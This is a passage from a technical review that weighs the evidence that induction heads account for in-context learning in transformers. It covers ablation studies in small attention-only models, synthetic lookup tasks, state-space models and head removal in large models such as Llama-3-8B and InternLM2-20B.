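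These models may also be better mainly because the copy component helps carry the training signal, rather than because it copies. Most of this signal is lost when it passes back from the vocabulary scores to the much smaller vectors inside the model. Godey and Artzi estimate the loss at more than 99% of the signal's magnitude in models with 135 million parameters. The copy component gives the signal a second path that preserves more of it. When they blocked this path but kept the component, the improvement over an ordinary model fell from 0.031 to 0.008 nats per token. They also trained models on single bytes, where the vocabulary is so small that the signal no longer has to be compressed into smaller vectors. These models relied on the copy component about as much as before, but predicted text no better than ordinary ones.

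Most of the improvement in loss therefore seems to come from better training of the ordinary layers. The same may be true of the few-shot scores, though the two control experiments did not test those. Because the whole model has improved, the scores do not show that copying drives few-shot learning. They also do not show that few-shot learning can work without induction, since the new component performs it. A sharper test would be to switch off the component in a trained model and measure how much few-shot accuracy remains with only four induction heads.

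### Models without attention heads

State-space models such as Mamba have no attention heads, so they have no induction heads in the usual sense. Instead, they read text one token at a time and update a fixed-size state. If such a model learns in context, then in-context learning is possible without induction heads, although the model may still do something equivalent to induction by other means.

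Akyürek and colleagues compared ten architectures on associative recall, where the prompt contains pairs of symbols and the model must supply the partner of one that appears again, as an induction head does. With 5,000 training examples, every architecture except the state-space model S4 learned the task. Those that succeeded included Mamba and the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997. But on the automaton task, most models other than the transformer did worse than simple n-gram counting unless they had a very large amount of training data. Standard attention thus makes this kind of matching easier to learn, but simple forms of it do not require attention heads.

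Other in-context tasks need no copying. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) analyses how Mamba learns to predict a number y from a list of numbers x. Each prompt gives several worked examples in which the same hidden weights w relate x to y. The answer for a new x is generally not in the prompt, so the model has to estimate w. According to the paper, the trained model holds this estimate in its running state and brings it closer to w as it reads the examples. This is in-context learning without induction heads or copying, but regression on synthetic numbers is very different from few-shot learning in language.

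These experiments provide much less evidence about language. Godey and Artzi added their copy component to small models built from Gated DeltaNet layers, which also keep a running state in place of standard attention. Perplexity fell by about 0.5 points on text like the training data and by 1 to 6 points on other text. Explicit copying therefore helps recurrent models too, but Godey and Artzi report only perplexity for these models. Neither of the other two works tests few-shot language tasks in a model without attention heads.

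High few-shot accuracy in a pure state-space language model would refute the claim that few-shot learning requires induction heads in every architecture, but not the 2022 hypothesis, which is about the mechanism that transformers use. The same result in a hybrid model, which has a few attention layers among recurrent ones, would be even less informative, because those few layers could form all the induction heads the model needs.

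## Small models and what they imply about large ones

Changing the architecture can show that in-context learning arrives earlier when induction is easier to learn, but not how much of the in-context learning in an ordinary trained model comes from induction heads. To measure that, Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small transformers and recorded how much of the difference in loss between early and late tokens disappeared. They call these ablations by far their strongest evidence for the models they cover.

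### Removing heads from attention-only models

The attention-only models have one to six layers, with 12 heads per layer. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from every saved snapshot, held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, and measured the change in the token-loss difference. Almost all of the in-context learning in these models appears to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change until the end of training at about 10 billion tokens. The token-loss difference alone could not show this, because it could stay constant even if the mechanism changed.

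A second measurement uses the 10,000 single-token losses from the principal component analysis. Olsson and colleagues listed how much each loss changed over the phase change and scaled the list to length one. They then took its dot product with the list of loss changes caused by ablating a head. A negative result means that ablating the head tends to undo the phase change, so tokens that had become easier to predict get harder again, and tokens that had become harder, like the "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", get easier. The results for induction heads are negative. This is much better evidence that induction heads changed the models' predictions during the phase change than the single Harry Potter paragraph is.

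The one exception is a head in the six-layer model that develops in the later half of training. It is not an induction head, but removing it also resembles reversing the phase change. Olsson and colleagues do not know what it does.

"Almost all" is also only an estimate. With attention patterns frozen, the heads' contributions to the logits nearly add up, but their effects on the loss do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two induction heads each add 4 to the logit of the correct token, and that its log-odds against all other tokens would be −2 without them. The loss is 0.002 nats with both heads, 0.13 with one and 2.13 with neither. Removing either head alone raises the loss by about 0.12 nats, so the two single effects add up to 0.25, but removing both raises it by 2.12. The effects of other heads that duplicate each other's work can be underestimated in the same way, so the induction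 heads' share could be overstated or understated. Removing all the induction heads at once would have measured their joint effect, but the experiment removed them only one at a time.

Ablation also removes everything a head does, and an induction head may do more than literal induction. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of this in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer attention-only models, his team replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the loss with that of a model without the head. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one position back preserved 99% of the head's benefit. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches of one token, or to the first token of the text, preserved about 65%. Adding two-token matches preserved another 10%.

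Even in a two-layer model, about a quarter of the induction head's benefit came from attention that these exact-match rules do not capture. The ablations are therefore stronger evidence for claims about induction heads than for claims about the literal copying rule that defines them.

### Small models with MLPs

The same experiments on small models with MLPs gave essentially the same results, but Olsson and colleagues treat them as only suggestive evidence that induction heads carry out most of the in-context learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise presents the causal ablation evidence only for the attention-only model.

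They are cautious about how to divide the credit because MLPs can exaggerate a head's importance as well as hide it. If an MLP needs input from two heads to produce a gain of 0.1 nats at late tokens, removing either head loses the whole gain, so the two heads appear to account for 0.2 nats between them. The effects of single ablations can therefore add up to more than the total effect as well as less, and the ablation results don't show which error is larger.

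Olsson and colleagues also list two results as unexplained. In the six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head has the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from what the hypothesis predicts. In the four-layer model, the effects of ablation are much less concentrated in a few heads than in any other model. Each model was trained only once, so it's hard to tell whether these results are accidents of a particular run or early signs of how larger models differ.

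None of this is evidence against the weaker claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning in models with MLPs. But neither these ablations nor the smeared-key experiment tested few-shot tasks, even in attention-only models.

### What the mechanism implies

A separate argument starts from how induction heads work. An induction head searches the earlier text for an example that resembles the current situation and predicts the same outcome. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which classifies a new case by looking up the most similar known one. Such algorithms improve with more examples, so induction heads should help more at the 500th token than at the 50th.

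This effect could be strong. If a token makes up one in 200 tokens of a text and occurs independently at each position, the chance that it has already appeared is about 22% after 50 tokens and 92% after 500. A head that attends to earlier occurrences would therefore have one available about four times as often after 500 tokens as after 50.

The same calculation shows why the argument can't establish the size of the contribution. If all tokens were this common and finding a match lowered the loss by 0.5 nats on average, induction would add about 0.35 nats to the token-loss difference, most of the observed 0.4. If a match lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats, induction would add 0.035, less than a tenth of the observed difference. The gain from a match depends on how often the same continuation follows and on how well the rest of the model would have predicted it anyway, and we can't determine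 either from the mechanism alone.

In small attention-only models, researchers can also work out how an induction head behaves from its weights, without running the model.

The first is copying. Multiplying out the weights of the output-value circuit gives a large table, with one row and one column per vocabulary entry, that lists how much attending to each token raises the logit of every other. A head copies if attending to a token mostly raises the logit of that same token. Olsson and colleagues summarise this with the table's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches those vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged or reverses:

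copying measure = (sum of eigenvalues) / (sum of their absolute values).

The measure is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a head that raises only the attended token has eigenvalues 1 and 1, so it scores 1. A head that raises only the other token has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so it scores 0. Many heads in transformers copy, not only induction heads.

The second is matching. When an induction head forms its keys from the output of a previous-token head, the main term in its attention score from position i to position j is

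W(token at i, token at j − 1).

W is another table over pairs of tokens, made by multiplying the weights of the two heads together. Each entry gives the score when the first token of the pair is the current token and the second is the token just before the attended position. An induction head needs high scores where the two tokens are identical, and those entries lie on the diagonal. The sum of the diagonal, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues, therefore measures how strongly the head favors exact matches.

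Every induction head had both properties in the small models that largely the same group had studied earlier. Olsson and colleagues also found that these measures of the weights agree well with the scores from random tokens in small attention-only models, so heads that behave like induction heads in these models also have the expected mechanism. They could not carry out this analysis for models with MLPs, so for those models the scores describe only behaviour.

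"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also considers what else could produce the in-context learning in the two-layer attention-only model. The only other candidate it identifies is the simple copying head of one-layer models, which evidently doesn't raise the token-loss difference much there. This leaves induction heads as the primary driver in the two-layer model.

This argument by elimination is reasonable but not conclusive. A simple copying head might be more useful in the second layer, where it can read what the first layer wrote, than in a one-layer model. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence for the majority claim as weak and do not extend it to models with MLPs. The ablations support the claim more directly.

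Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could handle translation if earlier layers represent a word and its translation with similar vectors. But this possibility is not evidence that large models use the mechanism for most of their in-context learning.

### Synthetic tasks built around a lookup

Researchers can study induction in more detail by training small transformers on artificial tasks. How easily a model learns induction in these experiments depends largely on the task. In another comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learn induction on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens. He suggested that the context length needed depends on how useful induction is for the data, not on the model.

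Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on a task that requires in-context learning. Each prompt contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a new image of one of the two characters, which the model has to label. The labels are drawn at random from a set of five for every prompt, so memorising which label belongs to which character doesn't help. The training data used 50 characters.

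The network first reached an accuracy of about 50% and stayed there for a while. It had learned to pick one of the two labels in the prompt, but not which one was correct. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%. The network also handled characters and pairs of labels it had never seen in training, so it had learned a general procedure.

During the plateau, the network already uses context to narrow five labels down to two. A uniform guess among five labels has a loss of 1.61 nats, and one among two has a loss of 0.69. By this measure, 57% of the total fall in loss came before the induction circuit formed, even though the task was designed to require one. Yet in the finished network, cutting off the first-layer heads from the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the second-layer induction heads account for nearly all of the accuracy. Measuring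 the gains that arrive when induction heads form can therefore give a very different estimate of their share of in-context learning than removing components after training.

The same experiment also shows that single ablations can be misleading. All the second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour, but removing any one of them except the strongest made almost no difference. Removing the strongest left accuracy at about 98%, and so did removing all the others, so the weaker heads together could replace it. Singh and colleagues then trained networks with only one working head in the second layer, and these also learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly.

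The experiments that revealed the three subcircuits used a network with a single induction head. The first subcircuit, in the first layer, attends to the previous token and passes on its identity. The second does the matching, and the third copies the label to the output.

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 training steps |
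| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's part | Matching and copying the label | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | First layer's part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer's part and copying the label | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| First layer's part and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential decline |

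The loss falls smoothly only when a single part is left to learn. Singh and colleagues illustrate why with a model whose output is a product of three learned quantities. In the simplest case, these are single numbers a, b and c, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc). When all three numbers are 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and only a is still 0.1, the rate is 0.9, about 90 times as fast. Learning is slow while all three are small and speeds up as they grow.

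The three parts also respond to different features of the data. More characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching. Reddy's earlier study tracked measurements of the network during training on a similar labelling task, which reveals correlations, whereas fixing parts of the circuit gives causal evidence about how it forms.

Muşat and colleagues' two-layer attention-only model also learned to look up labels in the prompt, and they derived how long the circuit takes to form. Under their simplifying assumptions, the three weights that make up the circuit always grow in the same order, and the total time increases with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple it.

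Sequence length seems to have a very different effect in natural text. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to language models implies that doubling the sequence length, with the same number of sequences per update, reduces the number of updates needed to form an induction circuit by about a third. One likely reason is that a language model learns from its prediction at every token, while the toy model learns only from its answer at the end of each prompt, so a longer prompt adds wrong candidates without adding anything to learn from. The same induction circuit can form under very different conditions in the two settings.

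Another group of tasks uses Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each token depends on the tokens just before it. *Unveiling Induction Heads* analyses how a transformer with two attention layers learns to predict such sequences when each token depends on the previous n. The prompt contains the statistics needed for a good prediction, but not a single correct answer. Suppose n is 1 and the sequence so far is A B A C A B A. A has been followed by B twice and by C once, so a reasonable estimate gives B a probability of two thirds. A head that attends equally to every token that followed an earlier A, and copies those tokens, predicts B and C in these proportions, so the task rewards a statistical form of induction.

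All these studies show that an induction circuit is sufficient for some kinds of in-context learning, and they explain how it forms much better than observing language models can. They can't show what share of in-context learning it accounts for in natural text, because their tasks favour lookup. Other tasks can make different mechanisms look important, such as gradient-like learning on regression tasks. Olsson and colleagues discuss synthetic data from a hidden Markov model, where the tokens depend on a changing state that the trained network can't observe. Recurrent networks called LSTMs learned these data better than transformers did, although they are usually worse at in-context learning on natural text. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the data did not reward what transformers are good at. Results from synthetic tasks that favour induction may likewise reflect the choice of task.

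### From small models to large ones

The remaining argument extrapolates from small models to large ones, because the measurements are similar at all sizes. Olsson and colleagues ask at what size the mechanism would change, and why none of their measurements would show the change.

Some measurements of induction heads differ with model size. In the small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, so their output goes directly into the prediction. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, more of them form in the second-to-last layer. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most form before the halfway point, so at least 20 later layers in the largest model can process their output. The heads' scores are also less sharply divided than in small models. Induction heads clearly exist at larger sizes, and Lieberum found candidates in publicly available versions of GPT-2 and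 GPT-Neo. But a head that supplies information to 20 later layers may have a different role from one that contributes directly to the prediction.

The similar token-loss differences are also weaker evidence than they appear. Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but Olsson and colleagues found that most of this advantage forms within the first ten tokens. After that, models of all sizes lower their loss by roughly the same amount. The token-loss difference is measured from the 50th token, so it leaves out the stretch where most of the advantage forms. Large models may extract more from those first tokens, or they may need less help from context because they know more about the world. If they extract more, the mechanism responsible would hardly affect the token-loss difference.

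A sharp change with size also has a precedent. One-layer transformers do not follow the same scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its loss, as deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this is because one-layer models lack induction heads. If so, adding a layer made a new mechanism possible, and someone who had studied only one-layer models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about deeper ones. Further layers might make other mechanisms possible.

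"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" considers a rival explanation, that other kinds of composition between heads form during the same phase change. This explanation becomes more plausible as models grow, because there are more pairs in which a later head could use an earlier one's output. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 such pairs, while the paper's 40-layer model, with 40 heads per layer, has about 1.25 million. Most of these pairs probably do nothing useful together, but if even a small fraction do, the model could contain many circuits besides induction.

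The curves would also be similar at every size if the rival explanation were true, so researchers could not distinguish the two explanations by collecting more of them. They would have to remove induction heads from larger models and compare the damage with that from removing other heads.

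## Removing induction heads from pretrained language models

A large model can lose most of its attention heads and still answer few-shot prompts about as well as before. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues removed heads from OPT-66B and measured its accuracy on 14 tasks, mainly question answering and common-sense reasoning, with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt. OPT-66B is an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters, about five times as many as the largest model Olsson and colleagues studied.

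OPT-66B has 64 layers of 72 heads, or 4,608 heads in total. Testing each head separately was infeasible, so Bansal and colleagues estimated its importance for a task as

importance = average of |output of the head · gradient of the loss with respect to that output|.

The gradient gives the change in loss for a small change in the head's output, so multiplying it by the whole output estimates how much the loss would change if the output were zero. One forward and backward pass over a dataset gives this score for every head. The researchers then zeroed the heads 10% at a time, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads had been zeroed.

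Few-shot learning may still depend on induction heads, because they could all be among the remaining 30%, nearly 1,400 heads. To see where they fell in the ranking, Bansal and colleagues added up the prefix-matching scores of all heads and tracked how much of the total was left after each removal step. Most of the total remained after they removed the first 20% of heads, and it fell steeply only after 40%. If importance were unrelated to prefix matching, the total would have fallen in proportion to the number of heads removed. Heads with high prefix-matching scores therefore tend to matter for these tasks, and somewhat more so when the prompt contains examples.

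The overlap is only partial, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that induction heads are not the only heads capable of such sophisticated behaviour. Their importance score also barely distinguishes between learning from examples and understanding the question. Head rankings for one and five examples have an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.37 for zero and five examples. A head can rank highly because it helps the model read the question, with or without examples in the prompt.

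Removing MLPs reduced accuracy more than removing heads did. With examples in the prompt, accuracy fell sharply once more than about 10% of the MLPs were removed. Any contribution the heads make to few-shot accuracy evidently depends on most of the MLPs as well.

### Removing the heads that score highest

Crosbie and Shutova tested induction heads directly by removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They removed either the top 1% of heads (about 10 in Llama-3-8B and 23 in InternLM2-20B) or the top 3% (about 31 and 69). In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads score at least 0.3, and some reach 0.98, so removing the top 3% removes roughly all the heads that specialise in prefix matching. They used mean ablation and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

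Their first tasks use invented labels, so the model has to learn from the examples what the labels mean. Each prompt lists short sequences with their labels and ends with a sequence that has none:

- In Repetition, sequences like "P L P L" have the label "Foo" and random letters have the label "Bar".
- In Recursion, "Foo" marks a letter followed by three copies of another, as in "V H H H".
- In Centre-embedding, "Foo" marks five letters that mirror each other around the middle one, as in "X B V B X".
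- In the word-pair tasks, a label stands for a combination of categories. For example, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". A harder version has four combinations and four labels.

The model's answer is the label it gives the highest probability, so guessing scores 50% with two labels and 25% with four. The table shows percentage accuracy with 10 examples for two-label tasks and 20 for four-label tasks.

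| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
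| InternLM2-20B, Repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

On Repetition, the intact Llama-3-8B scores 41.3 percentage points above chance. Removing about ten induction heads reduces that margin by 77%, while removing ten random heads from the same layers reduces it by 13%. The intact model scores 67.3% with five examples, which is better than the damaged model does with ten. InternLM2-20B is less affected, losing 39% of its margin when the top 1% of heads are removed and 41% when the top 3% are removed.

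The letter tasks are a flawed test of learning from examples because "P L P L" itself contains a repetition, which is what induction heads detect. Removing these heads could therefore stop the model from noticing the pattern in a new sequence, even if it could still learn from the examples which label such a pattern gets. Accuracy would fall to chance whether the model failed to notice the pattern or failed to learn its label. A zero-shot prompt can't show which failure occurred, because "Foo" and "Bar" mean nothing without examples.

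The word pairs avoid this problem. "Mango shark" contains no repetition, and in the two-label version Crosbie and Shutova made sure that a prompt ending in "mango shark" could not contain "mango monkey" as an example. The model therefore has to match categories instead of words. Removing the top 3% of heads still lowers Llama-3-8B's performance on this task by 30 points, compared with about one point for random heads. This is better evidence that high-scoring heads help the model learn from examples than the larger losses on the letter tasks are. InternLM2-20B loses only 6.5 points with two labels, but 36 with four.

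### Ordinary classification tasks

Crosbie and Shutova also tested the models on seven standard language tasks. They measured the gain from examples, which is accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none, because the models can partly do these tasks without examples. Each cell below gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy without examples, then with ten. They excluded one of the seven tasks, which asks what a pronoun refers to, because the intact model did not gain from examples.

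| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentence (SUBJ) | 52.6 → 74.7 | 52.7 → 60.7 | 53.7 → 73.2 |
| Same word sense in two sentences (WiC) | 51.4 → 61.6 | 51.3 → 57.1 | 52.0 → 59.3 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 70.0 → 80.2 | 69.2 → 79.8 | 70.0 → 77.7 |
| Does one sentence follow from another (RTE) | 71.1 → 79.4 | 67.2 → 72.6 | 69.0 → 77.3 |
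| Positive or negative review (SST-2) | 92.4 → 94.6 | 92.8 → 92.5 | 92.2 → 94.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 77.8 → 79.6 | 76.7 → 78.2 | 71.9 → 77.1 |

SUBJ gives the clearest result. Removing the top heads hardly changes accuracy without examples, but it cuts the gain from ten examples from 22.1 points to 8.0. Removing random heads only cuts the gain to 19.5. In InternLM2-20B, removing the top heads cuts the gain on SUBJ from 20.3 points to 11.9, while removing random heads makes almost no difference.

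The results on the other tasks are less clear. On hate speech, the gain from examples does not shrink. Crosbie and Shutova report a 113% fall in the gain on SST-2, but the intact model gained only 2.2 points there, so a drop of 2.5 points produces that figure. Percentage changes mean little when the intact model hardly benefits from examples. On BoolQ, removing random heads increases the gain, because accuracy without examples falls more than accuracy with them.

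To make the models rely more on the examples, Crosbie and Shutova replaced the usual labels with "Foo" and "Bar". With ten examples, Llama-3-8B still classified 94.0% of the SST-2 reviews correctly. Removing the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy to 70.7%, while removing random heads reduced it only to 93.0%. With the ordinary labels "Positive" and "Negative", removing the same top heads reduced accuracy by only 2.1 points. The reviews are the same in both versions, so the heads matter much more when the model has to learn from the prompt what the labels mean.

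This result does not hold for the other model, InternLM2-20B. On SST-2 with "Foo" and "Bar", its accuracy falls only from 94.1% to 93.4% when the top 1% of heads are removed, and to 92.3% when the top 3% are removed. Its accuracy falls much more on RTE with the invented labels, from 80.1% to 61.7%. Either InternLM2-20B has another way of linking sentiment to arbitrary labels, or the heads that do this have lower prefix-matching scores.

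### Blocking only the induction pattern

Removing a head removes everything it does, and a head that scores highly on random tokens may do something else on real prompts. Crosbie and Shutova therefore used a more selective method called attention knockout, which prevents a head from attending to chosen tokens and leaves the rest of the head in place. It sets the attention scores of those tokens to minus infinity, so they get a weight of zero.

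They blocked each token from attending to any token that had directly followed an earlier token of its own kind. In the word-pair tasks, a fruit could no longer attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits, and a colon could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. In the letter tasks, they applied the block only to labels, line breaks and colons. If the block lowers accuracy about as much as removing the whole head does, the head's contribution probably depends on this pattern of attention.

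The table compares the two methods for the top 3% of heads, with ten examples in each prompt.

| Model and task | Intact | Heads removed | Pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Repetition | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, Repetition | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 |

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern causes a drop in performance 82% as large as removing the heads does on Repetition, and 57% as large on the word pairs. The pattern seems to account for most of what these heads contribute, though on the word pairs much of the drop from removing them may come from other things they do.

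In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern does more damage than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on the pattern, but the extra damage can't come from lost information, because removing a head loses at least as much. More likely, blocking makes the head pass on the wrong information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head puts 60% of its attention on labels, 30% on the start of the text and 10% on other words. With the labels blocked, the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one, so the start of the text gets 75% and the other words 25%. The head then outputs a strong signal about tokens that normally get much less of its attention. Blocking an equal share of attention to unrelated tokens in the same heads would show how much damage the rescaling does by itself.

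Knockout also can't show how a head selects the right label. It blocks attention from the final colon to every earlier label, correct or not, so it would disable any head that attends to labels, however that head selects among them. Literal induction would not be enough to select the right one, because both "Foo" and "Bar" have followed earlier colons, and a head that matched only the current colon would attend to both. To solve the task, the head's queries and keys must also reflect the sequence before the colon.

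Crosbie and Shutova inspected the attention of individual heads and found some evidence of what they call "fuzzy" matching. At the final colon of one word-pair prompt, the highest-scoring head in Llama-3-8B attended mostly to labels, especially the correct one. At the end of "grape" in another prompt, it attended to words that had followed other fruits. The correct label did not stand out in every head they examined, however. Fuzzy matching resembles the broader version of the 2022 hypothesis, in which a head completes patterns by similarity.

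### From exact copying to classification

The more of a task copying can solve, the more the task should depend on induction heads. Bajaj and colleagues designed a list-copying task at the high end of this range, which only the Llama and Qwen models learned reliably. After recalling a letter, the intact instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B produced the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered this probability to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, removing the top 50 heads lowered it from 0.97 to zero, while removing random heads had no such effect.

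These results show that exact copying depends heavily on the highest-scoring heads, but only within a certain range. The instruction-tuned Qwen model also fell to zero when 100 random heads were removed. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing the top 25, leaving probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54 respectively. Results varied widely between prompts, so this difference may be noise. Still, a model can lose its ability to copy simply because too many heads of any kind have been removed.

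Bajaj and colleagues also tested the models without a task. They showed each model 500 words in random order, repeated one from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it. In Gemma-2-9b, this was about 0.07. Removing the top 100 heads reduced it to 0.002, about what a uniform guess among the 500 words would give. Removing 100 random heads reduced it almost as much, to 0.005. But in most of the other models, removing random heads made the correct word more likely. Some of the other heads may therefore counteract induction in an intact model, in which case random removal is not a neutral control.

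A slightly harder kind of copying requires the model to use more than the current token. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences from blocks that contain the same random tokens in different orders. If one block is A B C and another is C B A, either "C" or "A" can follow "B", and the model needs the token before "B" to tell which. In a harder version, the blocks themselves come in recurring orders, so the model sometimes has to look further back.

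Saanum and colleagues zeroed every head they had identified as an induction head in three Qwen2.5 models. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. This is a very clear ablation result, on a task that copying can solve completely if the head finds the right earlier occurrence.

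Saanum and colleagues also examined how induction heads select which earlier tokens to attend to. Some heads, mostly in earlier layers, attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Others, in later layers, learned over the course of the sequence to attend only to those from the matching block. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed a head that attends to the previous token, one layer before an induction head of this second type. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences, but it could barely pick out the ones from the matching block. The removed head therefore evidently supplies information about the wider context as well as the identity of the previous token.

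The same kind of selection appears in ordinary sentences. One prompt describes visits to San Antonio and San Francisco and ends "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". A later induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an earlier one attended to both about equally. The pattern held on average over 32 such prompts. Saanum and colleagues measured only attention here, so the result does not show how much the model's prediction depends on these heads.

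Classification with invented labels is further from simple copying, because the prompt contains both right and wrong labels and the model has to infer what the examples have in common. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* tests Llama-3.1-8B on the same five two-label tasks, with a modified version of the word pairs, and reports results separately for sequences with and without the pattern. The figures below give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the top 3% of heads are zeroed and the prompt has ten examples.

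| Task | Sequences with the pattern | Sequences without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −76.7 | +14.5 | −31.1 |
| Recursion | −77.1 | +18.7 | −29.2 |
| Centre-embedding | −75.4 | +37.9 | −18.8 |
| Word pairs, first set | −53.1 | +3.2 | −25.0 |
| Word pairs, second set | −63.2 | +18.3 | −22.5 |

Sequences with and without the pattern were equally common, so the average gives the change in overall accuracy. Part of the effect is that, without these heads, the model tends to treat every sequence as lacking the pattern. It therefore gets some sequences right that it used to get wrong, but only because it favours that answer. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this shift, but the averages confirm that the model also gets worse at telling the two kinds of sequence apart.

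The study also removed individual MLP neurons. It ranked them by how much more active they become when a model starts repeating itself, then zeroed 250 of the top-ranked ones in the last fifth of the layers. On sequences with the pattern, accuracy fell by 38 to 68 percentage points, nearly as much as when the heads were removed. These 250 neurons are only about 0.05% of the total, so a large drop after removing a few components is not unique to induction heads.

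According to the study, the heads detect the pattern and then activate the neurons, which promote the matching answer. Removing both groups reduced correct answers on these sequences by more than 90% in three of the five tasks, more than removing either group alone did. If the neurons responded only to these heads, removing the heads should already have eliminated the neurons' contribution. The larger drop suggests that the neurons also get input from elsewhere, perhaps induction heads outside the top 3%.

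None of these experiments removed induction heads and then tested tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt. Even the ordinary classification tasks have only two possible answers, both of which appear among the examples. The repetition-neuron study tested translation into English, but only after zeroing neurons, not induction heads. Zeroing the 250 late neurons lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, by 3.6 to 8.2 points with five examples and by 5.8 to 12.0 points with none. The head removals therefore support a role for induction heads in finding and reusing an answer from the context, but they don't test whether a model needs those heads to translate a new word after seeing a few translations.

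### What removal can miss or exaggerate

The number of heads removed can change the conclusion. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% lowers accuracy on the two-label word pairs by 3.2 points with ten examples, and removing the top 3% lowers it by 30.0. A researcher who removed only the top 1% might conclude that matching categories hardly depends on induction heads. The intact model scores 99.4% on this task, so it can probably lose some of its ability before accuracy falls. With five examples, where the intact model scores 83.1%, removing the top 1% lowers accuracy by 11 points.

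Choosing which heads to remove also depends on having a reliable score. Bajaj and colleagues report an average score of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% of heads reach 0.3 in the closely related Llama-3-8B. These results are hard to reconcile, especially because Bajaj and colleagues used longer random sequences, which would normally lower the scores of unspecialised heads. The two studies may therefore have removed different kinds of heads.

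Other heads may compensate for the missing ones. In InternLM2-20B, removing three times as many heads lowered accuracy on Repetition by only 0.9 points more. The remaining 72.5% accuracy might come from a different mechanism that was always active, or from weaker induction heads that contribute more once the strongest are removed. Accuracy after ablation therefore doesn't measure what the rest of the model contributed before. Zeroing all the induction heads, as Saanum and colleagues did, reduces this problem but leaves the model further from its normal state.

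An ablated model can also fail because its later layers receive unfamiliar activations. The repetition-neuron study found that Llama-3.1-8B produced broken outputs as more heads were removed. The study counted whatever the model produced next as its answer, so these outputs would lower the score even if the model could still tell the sequences apart. Crosbie and Shutova compared only the probabilities of the possible labels, which avoids this scoring problem.

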